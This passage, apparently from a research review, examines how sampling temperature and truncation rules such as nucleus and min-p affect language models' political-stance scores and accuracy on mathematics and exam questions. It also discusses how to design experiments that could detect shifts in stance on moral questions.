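Telling the model to be a Republican, with a short description of Republican views on government, moved the scores by two to three points. Changing the temperature moved no figure in the table by more than 0.08. Even asking the model to add a reason after its opinion had a larger effect, lowering the Republican score from −1.53 to −1.84.

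GPT-4o's top option likely already had most of the probability at T = 1, so lowering the temperature could change little, as expected at a lopsided fork. The digits from the same model changed a great deal with temperature, so the effect depends on how evenly a model divides probability among the answers to a particular question.

The averages may still hide some changes. If lowering the temperature raised agreement with one Republican statement and lowered it with another, the overall score could stay the same. Dong and colleagues also reran the 1% to 2% of queries that the model refused, so the scores exclude refusals and the table wouldn't show a change in how often the model declined to take a side.

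### Truncation on questions with a correct answer

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, compared truncation rules directly. He had thirteen open-weight models solve school mathematics problems and answer exam questions in their own words at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Ten of the models also ran with top-k at 40, nucleus at 0.95, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose raw scores are close enough to the highest. Each task had 50 questions, and the models answered each one three times per setting.

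Six of these ten models kept most of their accuracy across the whole temperature range. For those six, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at T = 0.7 or T = 1. In 96 comparisons, the largest gain was 3.3 percentage points, and the upper confidence bound on the largest true gain was 9 points. In the main set of models, applying nucleus or min-p before temperature scaling instead of after it changed accuracy by at most 4 points at these temperatures.

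This bears on the earlier worry that many small removals could add up. The exam solutions were typically about 400 tokens long. If a rule removed 3% of the probability at each step, and the removed tokens were one percentage point less likely than the kept ones to lead to a correct answer, truncation would raise accuracy by 400 × 0.03 × 0.01, or 12 points, which is more than La Rosa's upper bound. But he didn't measure how much probability the rules removed, and it may be well below 3% per step in mathematical text, where most tokens are nearly certain.

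Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if truncation turns as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. A moral question has no correct answer to score against, so one would have to compare the stance shares for each question separately, since a truncation rule could push answers to one question towards "for" and answers to another towards "against".

Six of the thirteen models were much more sensitive to high temperatures, losing 17 to 38 points on the exam questions between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. The share of their texts that ran into the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while wrong answers did not increase. La Rosa tested truncation rules on four of these six models at T = 1.3. Every rule improved the accuracy of all four, and the best rule for each task brought it back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7.

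The same could happen in an experiment on open moral questions. If an essay on eating meat turns into gibberish before it reaches a verdict, a judge model would probably code it as "no commitment". Raising the temperature would then seem to make the model more neutral, and turning on truncation more opinionated, although neither setting had changed the balance between "for" and "against". Essays that open with "Yes" might still be coded as taking the same stance even if the rest is nonsense, so the result would also depend on where the answers state their verdicts. The experimenter would have to count broken texts separately from answers that decline to take a side.

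The collapse also helps explain the dispute over min-p. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved accuracy, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that its advantage disappeared when they tried the same number of settings for every rule. La Rosa notes that the reported gains came from temperatures of 1.5 and above. When he raised the temperature to 2 on three models, accuracy under plain sampling collapsed in that range, and truncation helped there.

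Evidence that a truncation rule makes text more varied wouldn't show whether it affects stance, since wording can change while the stance stays the same. La Rosa measured only accuracy, and none of these four studies varied the truncation rule alone and recorded which positions the answers took.

Such an experiment needs more answers per question than most of these studies collected. A nucleus threshold of 0.95 can cause a shift of at most five points at a single fork. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size from an even split requires about 1,600 answers to the same question at each setting. For forced choices, the experiment could take much less work. Debevc and colleagues already use the probabilities of all four options, so applying a threshold to them would take only a calculation.
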